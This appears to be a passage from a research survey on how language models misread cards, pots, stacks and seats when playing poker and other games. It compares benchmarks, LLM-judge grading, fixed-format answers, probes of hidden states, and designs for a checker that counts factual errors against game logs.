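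Neither van der Hoeven nor TechRadar reports how many misstatements the models made or how many of the bluffs followed one. A reviewer who studies large pots and strange bluffs will find errors that mattered, because an error followed by an ordinary fold attracts no attention. The examples from the *GTO Wizard Benchmark* are biased toward harmless errors, because Provost and colleagues looked for mismatches between cards and text, which turn up most often before the flop, where they do least damage. The two sets of examples are therefore compatible, but neither shows what share of errors are harmless.

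### Poker standings

Win rates are far easier to find than error rates. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (February 2026) announced the platform's poker benchmark and a three-day tournament. For the full ranking, each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, for a total of 900,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time. The table compares some of these results with results against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands.

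| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | Against other models in *Game Arena* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | not included |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |
| o3 | not included | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | not included | +46.6 |

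Grok 4 did much better than Gemini 3 Pro in *Game Arena* but much worse against GTO Wizard AI. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that Grok re-raised very often, which worked mainly against weaker opponents. A model's rank therefore depends on its opponents, and a high rank does not show that the model reads the table accurately.

Results vary even more in smaller projects. In the 15,000 hands of *LLM Poker Arena*, GPT-5 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands. DeepSeek won the most hands but had the worst result in chips.

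These standings are already dated. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* included the line "None have won" in mid-2026, but the company updates its rankings hourly, so they may now include newer models. The published reports give no poker results or misreading rates for models released since the middle of the year. GPT-4 sometimes misread its cards completely, while the errors printed for GPT-5.3 concern only suits, so newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the 2 percent figure should not be applied to them.

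### Why a match record is not enough

In one profitable hand published from Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark, a model held a pair of aces on a flop of the three of spades, eight of hearts and ten of hearts. It bet 150 chips, called this "about 1/3 of my stack", and wrote that it would have 59 left. If 59 is right, the stack was 209 and the bet was 72 percent of it. The model also wrote that the board had no obvious straight or flush draws, but a player holding two hearts would have had a flush draw, and one holding a jack and a nine would have had an open-ended straight draw.

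The hand won 467 chips, and a comment beside it praises the "excellent value extraction". Correcting the claim about draws would have strengthened the case for betting, since a player with aces wants opponents to pay for their draws. It is harder to tell whether the stack error affected the bet. A model that wanted to bet a third of 209 chips would have bet about 70, but this one may have chosen 150 first and then described the bet inaccurately.

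Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, argue that a win rate does not show what a player did at each decision, because poor decisions still win some hands. They had three fairly small models play five simple games, including two simplified forms of poker, and compared every decision with a near-optimal strategy. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the near-optimal action varied, the model's action never depended on the state of the game, so misreading a card could not have changed it.

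That insensitivity depended partly on a setting that made the models always pick the most likely next word. In a wider set of 46 combinations, the number with a completely fixed action fell from 16 to 5 when Kingston and colleagues allowed a little randomness. The result shows that an action can stay the same despite an error because the model is barely responding to the game. However, the models were much smaller than those in the public matches, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens with GPT-5.3 or Claude.

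Nobody appears to have published a count of misread stacks, pots or positions from any of these matches. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports factual shortcomings in all the models it covers, including larger ones such as o4-mini, but gives only grades for them. In *Poker Arena*, Singla and colleagues profile each model along nine dimensions instead of giving it a single rank. *Game Arena*'s poker results consist of win rates and betting frequencies.

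For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count the retries that follow an illegal or badly formatted move. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Retries became more common as games went on and positions grew more complicated, and models often proposed moves that left their own king in check. Such errors are easy to count because the software rejects the move. If a poker model misstates the pot but then makes a legal call, the software accepts the call, and the error appears only in the model's text.

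Researchers could count factual errors in poker using the data released by the organisers of *Game Arena*, which include the complete game state, every action and any accompanying explanation. If a model misread its cards in 2 percent of hands, researchers could find about 3,600 such errors in its 180,000 hands, provided the explanations revealed them. They could sort these errors by betting round and pot size and check how often the action matched a solver's. To learn whether the model would have acted differently without the errors, they would still need to rerun the decisions with the facts corrected.

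## Checking statements in the reasoning against the game record

To count misstatements in thousands of explanations, researchers need a way to pick out each factual claim and compare it with the game record. They have searched the text for fixed patterns, asked a language model to grade the reasoning, had a language model list the claims for a game engine to check, and made the player state certain facts in a fixed format. None of these studies reports separate error rates for the stack, the pot and the player's seat, but together they show how to build a checker that would report them.

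### Searching the text for patterns

Singla and colleagues calculated a factual accuracy score for each of the seven models in their tournament. A program compares the explanations with the log, and no language model acts as a judge. The score is

0.35H + 0.25O + 0.20(1 − C) + 0.20D,

where each letter stands for a share between 0 and 1:

- H is the share of explanations after the flop that name the player's hand correctly, for example as a pair or a flush. The program accepts synonyms such as "set" and "trips".
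- O is the share of calls and folds for which the model states the pot odds to within five percentage points.
- C is the share of explanations after the flop that mention a card neither in the player's hand nor on the board.
- D is the share of explanations on the flop and turn that claim a draw the player really has.

The program finds cards by looking for a rank followed by a suit letter, as in "Ah" for the ace of hearts. The ace of spades needs special treatment because "As" is also an English word.

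Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the seven models, with a score of 0.74, and Kimi K2 was the least accurate, with 0.5955. Gemini nevertheless lost 2,095 chips over the 1,000 hands, while Claude Opus 4.6 won the most, 15,730, more than four times as much as any other model. Luck has a large effect on these totals, and the 95 percent interval for Gemini runs from a loss of 7,240 chips to a gain of 3,205. Kimi lost the most, 12,558 chips.

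An explanation that doesn't mention pot odds gets zero for that item, so a model that makes no mistakes but never mentions pot odds scores 0.75. If it never mentions draws either, it scores 0.55. Gemini's 0.74 could therefore come from explanations that leave out pot odds but are otherwise almost free of errors, or from explanations that cover everything but contain more errors.

The five-point tolerance also lets large errors through. With a pot of 150 and a call of 50, the pot odds are 25 percent, so the program accepts any figure from 20 to 30 percent. A model could misread the pot as anything between about 117 and 200 and still pass. With a pot of 200 and a call of 10, it could even misread the pot as 1,000, because the pot odds would only fall from 4.8 to 1.0 percent. Many of these errors wouldn't change a good player's decision, so the tolerance makes sense for judging play, but it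 makes a count of misstatements too low.

The search for invented cards has the opposite fault and can flag a correct sentence, as it did when Kimi's reasoning mentioned that an opponent might have a higher flush. However, the program finds the best five cards among all those available, so it would have recognised Kimi's own flush. The paper's commentary missed that flush, so human annotations need checking too.

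The formula ignores stacks, pot sizes and seats. A separate score for "positional awareness" uses only the log to measure how often a model enters the pot from each seat, regardless of what the model writes about its position. In one hand that Singla and colleagues annotate, Grok 4 raised to 300, and the short reason printed beside the raise places it in the cutoff, the seat just before the button. But only DeepSeek and Claude still had to act after Grok, and Claude was the big blind, so DeepSeek was the small blind and Grok was on the button. If the reason is in Grok's own words, Grok misstated its position. The error probably didn't change the action, because a player can profitably raise with more hands from the button than from the cutoff.

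In the same hand, four of the five folds have no recorded reasoning. Models fold most of their hands before the flop, so if such gaps are common, any count based on the text will miss many errors made before a fold, and those errors are often harmless.

### Asking a language model to grade

Unlike simple pattern matching, a language model can usually recognize that "if the opponent has the ace" describes a possibility. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade the factual alignment of 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the average grades in limit Texas hold'em and in Leduc hold'em, a much simpler game with a six-card deck. It also shows each model's average result in chips over 100 games against conventional poker programs.

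| Model | Leduc: factual grade | Leduc: chips | Limit hold'em: factual grade | Limit hold'em: chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | −135.5 | 0.30 | −205.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | −73.0 | 0.87 | −121.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.23 | −9.1 | 1.52 | −44.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | +14.0 | 1.61 | −46.7 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | −2.6 | 1.65 | −42.2 |

Models with higher grades generally did better. In Leduc hold'em, the models rank in the same order by grade as by chips, and in limit hold'em only Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1-mini change places. With five models of very different ability, this may only mean that more capable models are better at both reading and playing.

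The average grade for o4-mini's explanations, 1.56 out of 2, doesn't determine how many contained an error. If all grades were whole numbers, the share with an error could be anywhere from 22 percent, if each of those received 0, to 44 percent, if each received 1. Even that range is uncertain, because 20 whole-number grades always average to a multiple of 0.05, and 1.56 is not one. The judge presumably gave some fractional grades or graded the same text more than once. The sample is also small. With whole-number grades, the standard error of o4-mini's average would be between about 0.11 and 0.19, so its deficit of 0.17 to GPT-4.1-mini in Leduc hold'em could easily be chance.

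GPT-4.1-mini, which received the highest grade in Leduc hold'em, was also grading itself. Language models tend to favour their own output, so when Singla and colleagues scored how well a model read its opponents, they did not use judges from its own family. They were less consistent when judging bluffs. They describe the judge as coming from a family outside the tournament, but they name it as GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

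Dai and colleagues report high agreement between the judge and human graders. The judge also gave full marks to 20 examples of professional-style reasoning that the researchers prepared as a reference, which shows that it seldom finds faults where there are none. To learn how often it misses real errors, one would have to test it on explanations with known errors.

The grade also covers poor estimates by models that read the cards correctly, such as GPT-4o's underestimate of a king and a ten. Training experiments suggest that such estimates account for much of the score. Dai and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then rewarded it for actions a solver favoured. In limit hold'em, its grade for avoiding crude rules of thumb rose from 1.00 to 1.88, but its factual grade rose only from 0.87 to 1.12.

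The researchers then built ToolPoker, a version of the same model that can query a solver while it reasons. One query returns the recommended action, the hand's equity and the hands the opponent is likely to hold. ToolPoker's factual grades were close to perfect in both games, and it won an average of 45 chips in limit hold'em, where the untrained model had lost 121.6. A solver can supply an equity but can't help a model identify its own cards, so the earlier low grades probably came mostly from bad estimates. However, the researchers had used the same kinds of grades to filter the training examples, which makes the comparison less reliable because the model may have learned to write in a style that the judge grades highly.

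ToolPoker still lost slightly to the strongest conventional programs, which Dai and colleagues attribute to occasional errors in calling the tool. A misread card could do more damage in such a system than in ordinary play. If the model gives the solver the wrong cards, the solver returns the right action for a different hand, and a model trained to follow the solver will probably take it.

### Extracting claims for a game engine to check

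A chess engine can check a claim about the board exactly, but it can't read prose. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) therefore used a language model to find the claims. They trained many versions of Qwen2.5-7B, first on example texts and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to chess questions. Every version chose a move in 400 positions. Llama 4 Maverick then listed every move mentioned in the reasoning and every piece with its stated square, and the engine checked whether the moves were legal and the pieces were on those squares. Accuracy is the share of listed items that were correct.

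This method can catch errors like those in one of the paper's examples, where Llama 4 Maverick was the player. The model copied out the board, then wrote that its king was on e7, although the board showed it on f7. It considered moving a rook from f8, which held a bishop, and a pawn from g7, which was empty. It then chose a legal knight move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues kept the example for training because the move met their quality threshold, even though the reasoning contained at least three false claims about the board.

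The next table compares the accuracy of the moves mentioned with the quality of the moves chosen. Quality is the chosen move's rank among all legal moves, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so random legal moves would average 0.5. Average quality excludes illegal choices.

| Model | Mentioned moves that were legal | Quality of chosen moves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 12% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 0.62 |
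| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on the task of choosing a move | 76% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained mainly on single best moves | 83% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained mainly on best sequences of moves | 88% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on both | 90% | 0.83 |

Accuracy and move quality mostly rise together, with a correlation of about 0.8 in the published figures for the 12 versions that went through reinforcement learning. Accuracy before reinforcement learning also predicted how well a version performed afterwards.

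The version trained only on choosing a move is the clearest exception, with 76 percent accuracy but almost random move quality. It made trivial moves 55 percent of the time, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or moving a king or rook back and forth. Such moves are usually legal, so a model that mentions little else makes few errors but still plays badly. A poker model could likewise avoid misstatements by writing only "my hand is weak".

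These comparisons are between models, so they don't show whether a given model plays worse in positions where it has just made a false claim, which is closer to the question of whether errors change actions. The matched comparison suggested earlier for poker decisions would work here too. Even then, a true claim may have nothing to do with the move. In one position, the version trained mainly on single best moves discussed its king and rooks, then played b2 to b3, a move it hadn't mentioned.

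The method can also produce false alarms. If a model plans to move a pawn from a2 to a4 and then to a5, the engine may reject the second step because the pawn isn't on a4 yet. It may also reject a move by the opponent. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found such cases rare when they reviewed the output. False alarms may be more common in poker, where players routinely calculate what the pot will be after a call.

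### Requiring answers in a fixed format

In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models play eight games. Before each move, the models answered two or three set questions in a marked format, so the researchers didn't have to find claims in free text. Programs based on the rules of each game computed the correct answers.

In Texas hold'em, a model had to find its starting hand in a list of winning probabilities and copy out the number. After the flop, it had to rank its best hand on a scale from 1 (royal flush) to 10 (high card). No questions covered the stack, the pot or the seat. GPT-4o did best on both questions, getting 95 percent of the probabilities and 75 percent of the ranks right. Llama 3.1 405B got 92 and 44 percent right. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

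The *GAMEBoT* prompt lists the chances of winning with different hands, so the model can misread a number that it would otherwise have to estimate. The prompt lists a 59 percent chance for a king and a ten, the hand that GPT-4o underrated, so a model that wrote 40 percent would contradict the prompt.

The same prompt includes a suggested rule of raising when the listed probability is above 57 percent, folding when it is below 43 percent, and otherwise checking or calling. A model that follows this rule can misread an ace and a king as an ace and a queen without changing its action, because the listed probabilities, 64.9 and 64.0 percent, are both above 57 percent. If it misreads a king and a ten as a king and a nine, the probability falls from 59 to exactly 57 percent, and it calls instead of raising. This format therefore makes it easy to tell which errors should change the action, at least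 for a player who follows the rule.

The pattern was less consistent in real games. When the published scores are averaged over all eight games, the scores for intermediate answers and for results have a correlation of about 0.92, but in hold'em alone the correlation is only about 0.32. Mistral Nemo scored 0.13 out of 1 for its hold'em answers but finished well ahead in chips, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.68 and lost. Luck, playing style and harmless errors could all weaken the connection. Some errors were clearly harmful, though. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips.

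A model can understand the game and still give a wrong or missing answer in the required format. In Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 often failed to give its intermediate answers in the form the prompt required. It scored 0.176 on them, against 0.854 for o1-preview, although the two models won eight games each when they played each other.

The questions can also affect how a model plays. With the *GAMEBoT* prompt, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe against a copy of itself that had to give only its move. The prompt also contained strategy advice, so the questions may not explain all of the wins. Still, an error rate measured with such a prompt may be lower than in reasoning that a model writes freely.

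A researcher could ask a model for the whole game state instead of two or three facts. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in formal logic and asked them to write out every fact about the position after a move. A simulator checked the results. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the entire position right 95.6 percent of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 31.3 percent of the time.

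Individual facts were correct much more often than complete states. In chess, Llama's lists overlapped with the correct ones by 97.3 percent (the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either), but only 15 percent of its positions were entirely right. A poker study that asks for all cards, stacks, bets and seats should therefore report accuracy for both single facts and complete states.

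### A checker for stack, pot and position

A checker based on the methods above could count misstated stacks, pots and seats in free text. It would rebuild the game state from the log, use a language model to extract the claims, and use an ordinary program to compare the claims with that state.

A checker should consult the log first because the prompt may be inconsistent. An example prompt from Singla and colleagues lists seven stacks totaling 7,000 chips, which is every chip in the tournament, but also shows 250 chips in the pot. The listed stacks probably date from the start of the hand. The checker should calculate the current stacks and pot from the starting stacks and all bets since, and confirm that they add up to the tournament total. Where the prompt and the log disagree, it shouldn't count a claim that matches either one as a misreading. It should also exclude explanations written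 by the software. In fewer than 2 percent of decisions in that tournament, the software could not interpret the model's response and substituted a standard action with a generic explanation.

For each remaining explanation, a language model lists every claim about a stack, the pot or a seat. For each claim, it copies the exact words and records whose stack or seat they refer to, the value, the unit, and whether the sentence is about the present, the past or a possible future. The program then checks that the quoted words appear in the explanation, which catches claims that this language model made up.

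Next, the program converts all amounts to chips. With a big blind of 2, "95 big blinds" means 190 chips. The program must also account for chips a player has already bet. In the hand with Grok's raise, Claude wrote that it was raising to $800, but the log shows 700 because Claude had already posted a big blind of 100. Both figures are right, but a program that compared them directly would wrongly report an error.

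The checker must also decide which moment a claim refers to. In the two-player hand from *Game Arena* described earlier, GPT-5 mini has 190 chips on the river and faces a bet of 10 that brings the pot from 20 to 30. Suppose its explanation contained the sentences in this table.

| Sentence | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The pot is 15 big blinds." | 30 chips now | Correct |
| "There are 20 chips in the pot." | 30 now, 20 before the bet | Correct for an earlier moment |
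| "The pot is 25." | Never 25 in this hand | Wrong |
| "I'll have 180 left if I call." | 190 − 10 = 180 | Correct |
| "I have 180 left." | 190 now, 180 after a call | Correct for a later moment |
| "I have to act first." | The opponent acted first | Wrong |
| "If the bet were 50, I would fold." | No such bet | Excluded |

A strict checker compares each claim with the current state and finds four errors among the six factual claims. A lenient checker also accepts values that were true earlier or will be true after the call, and it finds two. Researchers should report both counts, since the true number of errors is probably between them.

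The check leaves out the last sentence in the table because it describes a bet that nobody made. It keeps the sentence about having 180 left after a call, which is also hypothetical, because the log determines whether it is true. The checker should store corrected statements separately, so that "98 chips, no, 198" doesn't count as an error that reached the decision.

Seat names depend on the number of players. In a two-player game the small blind is also the button, so either name is correct. The safest method is to convert each name to a place in that round's betting order and compare the places. Phrases such as "in position" need to be converted too, and they refer to the rounds after the flop unless the text indicates otherwise.

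Some claims have no single correct value. In the hand discussed above, Claude wrote that it would collect $500 in "dead money" if its opponent folded, while the paper's commentary gives the figure as $400. The pot then held 550 chips, 100 of them Claude's own. "Dead money" can include or exclude several of the bets in the pot, so the checker should mark the claim as ambiguous and leave it out of the error rate.

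For all other claims, the program allows for ordinary rounding, so that "about 200" can describe 190 chips, and records the size of each error. Researchers need the size later to check whether the true and false values lie on opposite sides of a calling threshold. The program should also record how many claims each explanation contained, so that a model that writes nothing about the pot gets no score for pot sizes rather than a score of zero.

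Someone has to check the program's flags by hand, because when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate program produces many false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of 5,000 decisions contain a misstatement, and the program catches 90 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of the other decisions. It then finds 90 real errors and raises 98 false alarms. A person can remove the false alarms by reading all 188 flagged explanations.

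The ten missed errors are harder to find because they are among the 4,812 decisions the program did not flag, and a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one of them on average. A researcher can instead plant errors by changing a number or a seat in explanations known to be correct, then count how many the checker catches. Similar tests have exposed errors that language-model judges miss. The planted errors should include some that are hard to detect, such as the opponent's stack size in place of the player's, or the test will make the checker look better than it is.

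## Misread facts, wrong inferences and unexecuted decisions

A checker can show that a model misstated the pot, but not that the misstatement caused a bad action. The model may instead have drawn an invalid inference from correct facts, or failed to carry out its decision. Suppose the pot is 150, a call costs 50 and the model's hand has 20 percent equity. The model should fold, because a call needs 25 percent equity. The table gives constructed examples of reasoning with at least one mistake.

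| Mistake | Reasoning | Action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | "The pot is 250, so I need 17 percent. I have 20, so I call." | Call | No |
| Invalid inference | "I need 25 percent and have 20, so I call." | Call | No |
| Decision not carried out | "I need 25 percent and have 20, so I fold." | Call | No |
| Wrong input, too small to matter | "The pot is 170, so I need 23 percent. I have 20, so I fold." | Fold | Yes |
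| Wrong input and invalid inference | "The pot is 250, so I need 17 percent. I have 20, which is too weak, so I fold." | Fold | Yes |

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Minhua Lin, Enyan Dai and colleagues call the mismatch between models' reasoning and their play a "knowing-doing gap". The term doesn't distinguish invalid inferences from decisions the model didn't carry out.

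### Four labelled lines

Wang built a poker simulator that separates these steps. Four copies of one model play at the same table. Each starts every hand with 10,000 chips, and the big blind is 10. Before acting, the model writes its equity, the pot odds, the decision rule and its decision on four labelled lines. A program estimates the true equity from 500 random simulations and applies Wang's reference rule, with its five-point margin between calling and raising.

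Claude Haiku 4.5 made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands, and 1,928 of its responses were complete enough to analyse. Its action matched the reference in 62.1 percent of these. Its stated equity was within 15 percentage points of the computed value 68.8 percent of the time. Wang could classify 653 of the 731 actions that did not match.

| Cause of the mismatch | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
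| Stated equity off by more than 15 points | 37.8% | 247 |
| Rule misapplied to plausible inputs | 33.4% | 218 |
| Decision close to a threshold | 28.8% | 188 |

In one logged response, Haiku misapplied a rule it had just written. It gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Adding the five-point margin to the pot odds gives a raising threshold of 0.217, so under the rule it should have raised. It called instead, citing "marginal strength against multiple opponents". The reference action was also a raise, so the stated equity was accurate enough to give the right action, and the mistake was in the inference.

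It is less clear whether this was bad poker. The rule doesn't account for later betting, and calling with a middling hand against several opponents can be sensible. Wang correctly points out that comparing the stated decision with the stated rule doesn't require the rule to be good, but the prompt supplied the rule's exact wording and told Haiku to write it down. Some of the 218 cases may therefore be conflicts between a crude rule and the model's better judgment, rather than failures to reason.

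In 99.5 percent of those cases, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would err about equally often in both directions. This holds only if the rule prescribes caution about as often as aggression, and it may not. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, so the rule, applied literally, prescribes a raise with any hand above 5 percent equity. Haiku's stated equity exceeded the raising threshold by 19 points on average, which is better evidence that it wasn't simply confusing the numbers.

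Wang also tested a prompt that told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, and matching actions rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. The two changes are about the same size, so most of the decisions in which Haiku stopped misapplying the rule probably went from a mismatch to a match.

The share of errors due to misapplied rules varies a lot. It was about 8 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering. An earlier version of Wang's paper, based on 791 decisions by Haiku, put it at 65 percent. The revised version still gives 65 percent in its conclusion, although its results now put the share at about a third.

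### Wrong equities behind matching actions

Wang doesn't report how often a wrong input accompanied a matching action, but the published totals allow a rough estimate. If 31.2 percent of about 1,900 stated equities were off by more than 15 points, there were about 600 such errors. Wang found 247 of them among the classified mismatches, and the 78 mismatches that Wang could not classify may contain more. That leaves about 275 to 353 badly wrong equities with a matching action, assuming that no mismatch listed as close to a threshold also had a badly wrong equity.

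| Stated equity | Actions that matched the reference |
|---|---|
| Off by more than 15 points | 46–59% |
| Within 15 points | 64–69% |

Haiku thus chose the recommended action despite a badly wrong equity estimate in 14 to 18 percent of all decisions, or roughly half of the decisions with such an estimate. When the equity error was large, Haiku matched the recommended action 5 to 23 percentage points less often. The true effect of these errors could be larger or smaller, because Haiku may misjudge its equity mostly in hands that are difficult for other reasons.

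Some of these matches probably involve two mistakes. If the true equity in the logged example had been 0.20 instead of about 0.42, the reference action would have been a call. Haiku's response would then have counted as a match, even though it overestimated its hand and misapplied the rule.

These are errors of estimation, not strictly misstatements. The pot-odds line is closer to a factual claim, because the prompt gives both the pot and the cost of calling. In Wang's example prompt, the pot is 15 and a call costs 10, so the line should be 0.40. Any other figure, apart from rounding, is a misreading or an arithmetic mistake. However, the category for input errors covers only equity.

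Wang says the decision logs are public. If they contain the four lines, the pot, the cost of calling, the computed equity and both actions, a short program could replace the estimate above with an exact count. It could also insert the correct equity or pot odds into the rule and check whether the recommended action changes. Only reruns would show whether Haiku itself would have acted differently.

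The reference is also noisy. With 500 simulations, an equity near 40 percent has a standard error of about two points, and the rule recommends a call over a range only five points wide, so some mismatches close to a threshold may be errors in the reference. The detailed results come from only two models, and Haiku 4.5 is a small one, so the rates may not apply to stronger models.

### Finding the decision in the text

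Researchers need to know what a model decided before they can measure whether it carried out the decision. Wang compared two methods of identifying the decision. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision. Another read a line beginning with "DECISION:" that the prompt required the model to write. The table shows how often the decision found by each method differed from the action. The percentages in brackets are the shares of responses in which the program found a decision.

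| Model | Mismatch, decision taken from phrases | Mismatch, decision taken from the labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 1.4% (62%) |

The first program fails when the text discusses several actions. For example, it would record a raise from "It is best to call here, since I should raise only with a stronger hand". With this program, Haiku's actions would appear to contradict its stated decisions about a quarter of the time, when the real figure is probably around 1 percent.

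The labelled line makes it easy for the action to match the decision, though, because the model writes "DECISION: call" and almost immediately has to repeat "call" as its action. The low mismatch rates show that models can reliably repeat a stated decision, but not that the earlier reasoning led to that decision.

Carrying out a decision is harder when the action needs more than one word. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies models that operate phone apps from screenshots. A correct action has to match a reference in both type and details, such as where to tap or what text to enter. The paper sorts each step by whether the reasoning implied the correct action and whether the model took it.

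| | Correct action taken | Wrong action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Reasoning implies another action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

In 14 of the 18 pairings of six models with three datasets, the reasoning implied the correct action more often than the model took it, so execution gaps outnumbered reasoning gaps. Even the largest UI-TARS model, with 72 billion parameters, had an execution gap in more than 10 percent of steps on one dataset.

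This is far above the 0.7 to 1.8 percent in Wang's poker games. Tapping the right place on a screen is harder than repeating a word, but the measurement may also explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues had another model infer the intended action from free text, and some apparent execution gaps may be that model's mistakes. They report high accuracy against human judgments, but they discarded the samples that the two annotators disagreed on or that either found undecidable, which were probably the hardest to interpret.

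The reasoning gap concerns the action that the reasoning implies, whether or not the stated facts are true, so it does not supply the missing count of wrong reasoning with a correct action. "The pot is 170, so I fold" would count as correct reasoning if folding was right, even if the pot was a different size. The model that infers the implied action also sees the screenshot, so it may pick the correct button even when the reasoning describes the wrong one, which would understate the reasoning gap. On one dataset, reasoning gaps were the more common kind of gap for two model families. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts learned in training, which let a model choose a familiar action while ignoring or contradicting its written reasoning.

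### What models represent, report and do

A model may have the right information internally and still report it wrongly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three open-weight models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The researchers trained linear probes on the models' hidden states, which are lists of numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Each probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something the model had to infer, such as an opponent's card. The researchers also asked the model for the same information in words.

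The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five tasks, including one where the model had to infer an opponent's card from the betting in the paper's simplified three-player poker game. The exception was guessing a secret word in the party game The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the hidden states.

The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from many games with the answers supplied, while the models answered without extra training. To check whether the probes were merely reconstructing answers from the visible history, the researchers tested a linear predictor that used only that history. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent plays each action, but no better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or identifying which type of opponent the model faced. The probe did better than chance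 at both, so on those two tasks the hidden states contain more than a copy of the prompt.

The researchers then tested how well the models used their estimates. In a repeated game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The researchers calculated the best reply to the decoded estimate of the opponent's habits, and it earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. This figure overstates the problem because they scored the model's full probability distribution, so any probability given to the worse action lowered the model's score. But they found the same pattern when they used only the model's most likely action.

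Llama closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, but the best reply to its decoded estimate would have captured 96.2 percent of the improvement still available. Replies based on the models' verbal estimates also beat their actual play, so the result doesn't depend on the probes.

Wrong beliefs about the opponent can't fully explain Llama's losses. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. B is therefore the best action whatever the opponent does. With randomly drawn payoffs, half the games have such an action on average. A player who always took it, and tossed a coin in the other games, would close more than half of the gap between random and optimal play. Llama did worse, so it must either have missed some of these easy choices or played worse than a coin toss in the other games.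 One cause may be a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

In another experiment, Llama had to work out from payoff tables which of two types of opponent it faced. The probes identified the type less accurately than in simpler versions of the task, but Llama chose the best reply 94 percent of the time. It seems to have made good decisions based on poor beliefs, though ties between actions may explain part of this result. In the printed example, an opponent of either type who plays the equilibrium strategy makes Llama's two actions equally good, so no belief about the type could lead to a worse choice.

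The researchers also changed the hidden states directly, pushing them towards a different belief about the opponent. In about 70 percent of trials in the repeated games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make if the belief were true, against 50 percent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in the simplified poker game, the rate was close to chance. Either the models make little use of this information about the opponent, or the probes capture only part of what they use.

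GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better. Replying to its own verbal estimate would have improved its payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, although this rose to 28.1 percent with three.

These results concern things a model has to infer, and the open-weight models gave their actions without explanation, so the results don't show whether a model that writes the wrong stack size has the right one internally. Researchers could test that by training a probe on stack sizes and applying it to decisions in which the explanation misstates the stack. If the probe recovered the true value, the error might have arisen only in the writing, though further tests would be needed to show that the model used that value.

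### When better information would not help

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected loss from a decision into two parts. One is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given what the model believes. The other is the value of perfect information, how much more the model could expect to gain by knowing the true state before choosing.

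Suppose a model playing poker assigns equal probability to a pot of 150 chips and a pot of 300. A call costs 50, and the model has 20 percent equity. Calling loses 10 chips on average if the pot is 150 and gains 20 if it is 300, for an average gain of 5. Folding gains nothing, so a model that folds has a belief-action gap of 5. Given the actual pot size, the model could fold in the first case and call in the second, for an average gain of 10. The value of perfect information is therefore another 5. With 40 percent equity, calling is right for either pot, so perfect information has no value, and mistaking one pot for the other leaves the right decision unchanged.

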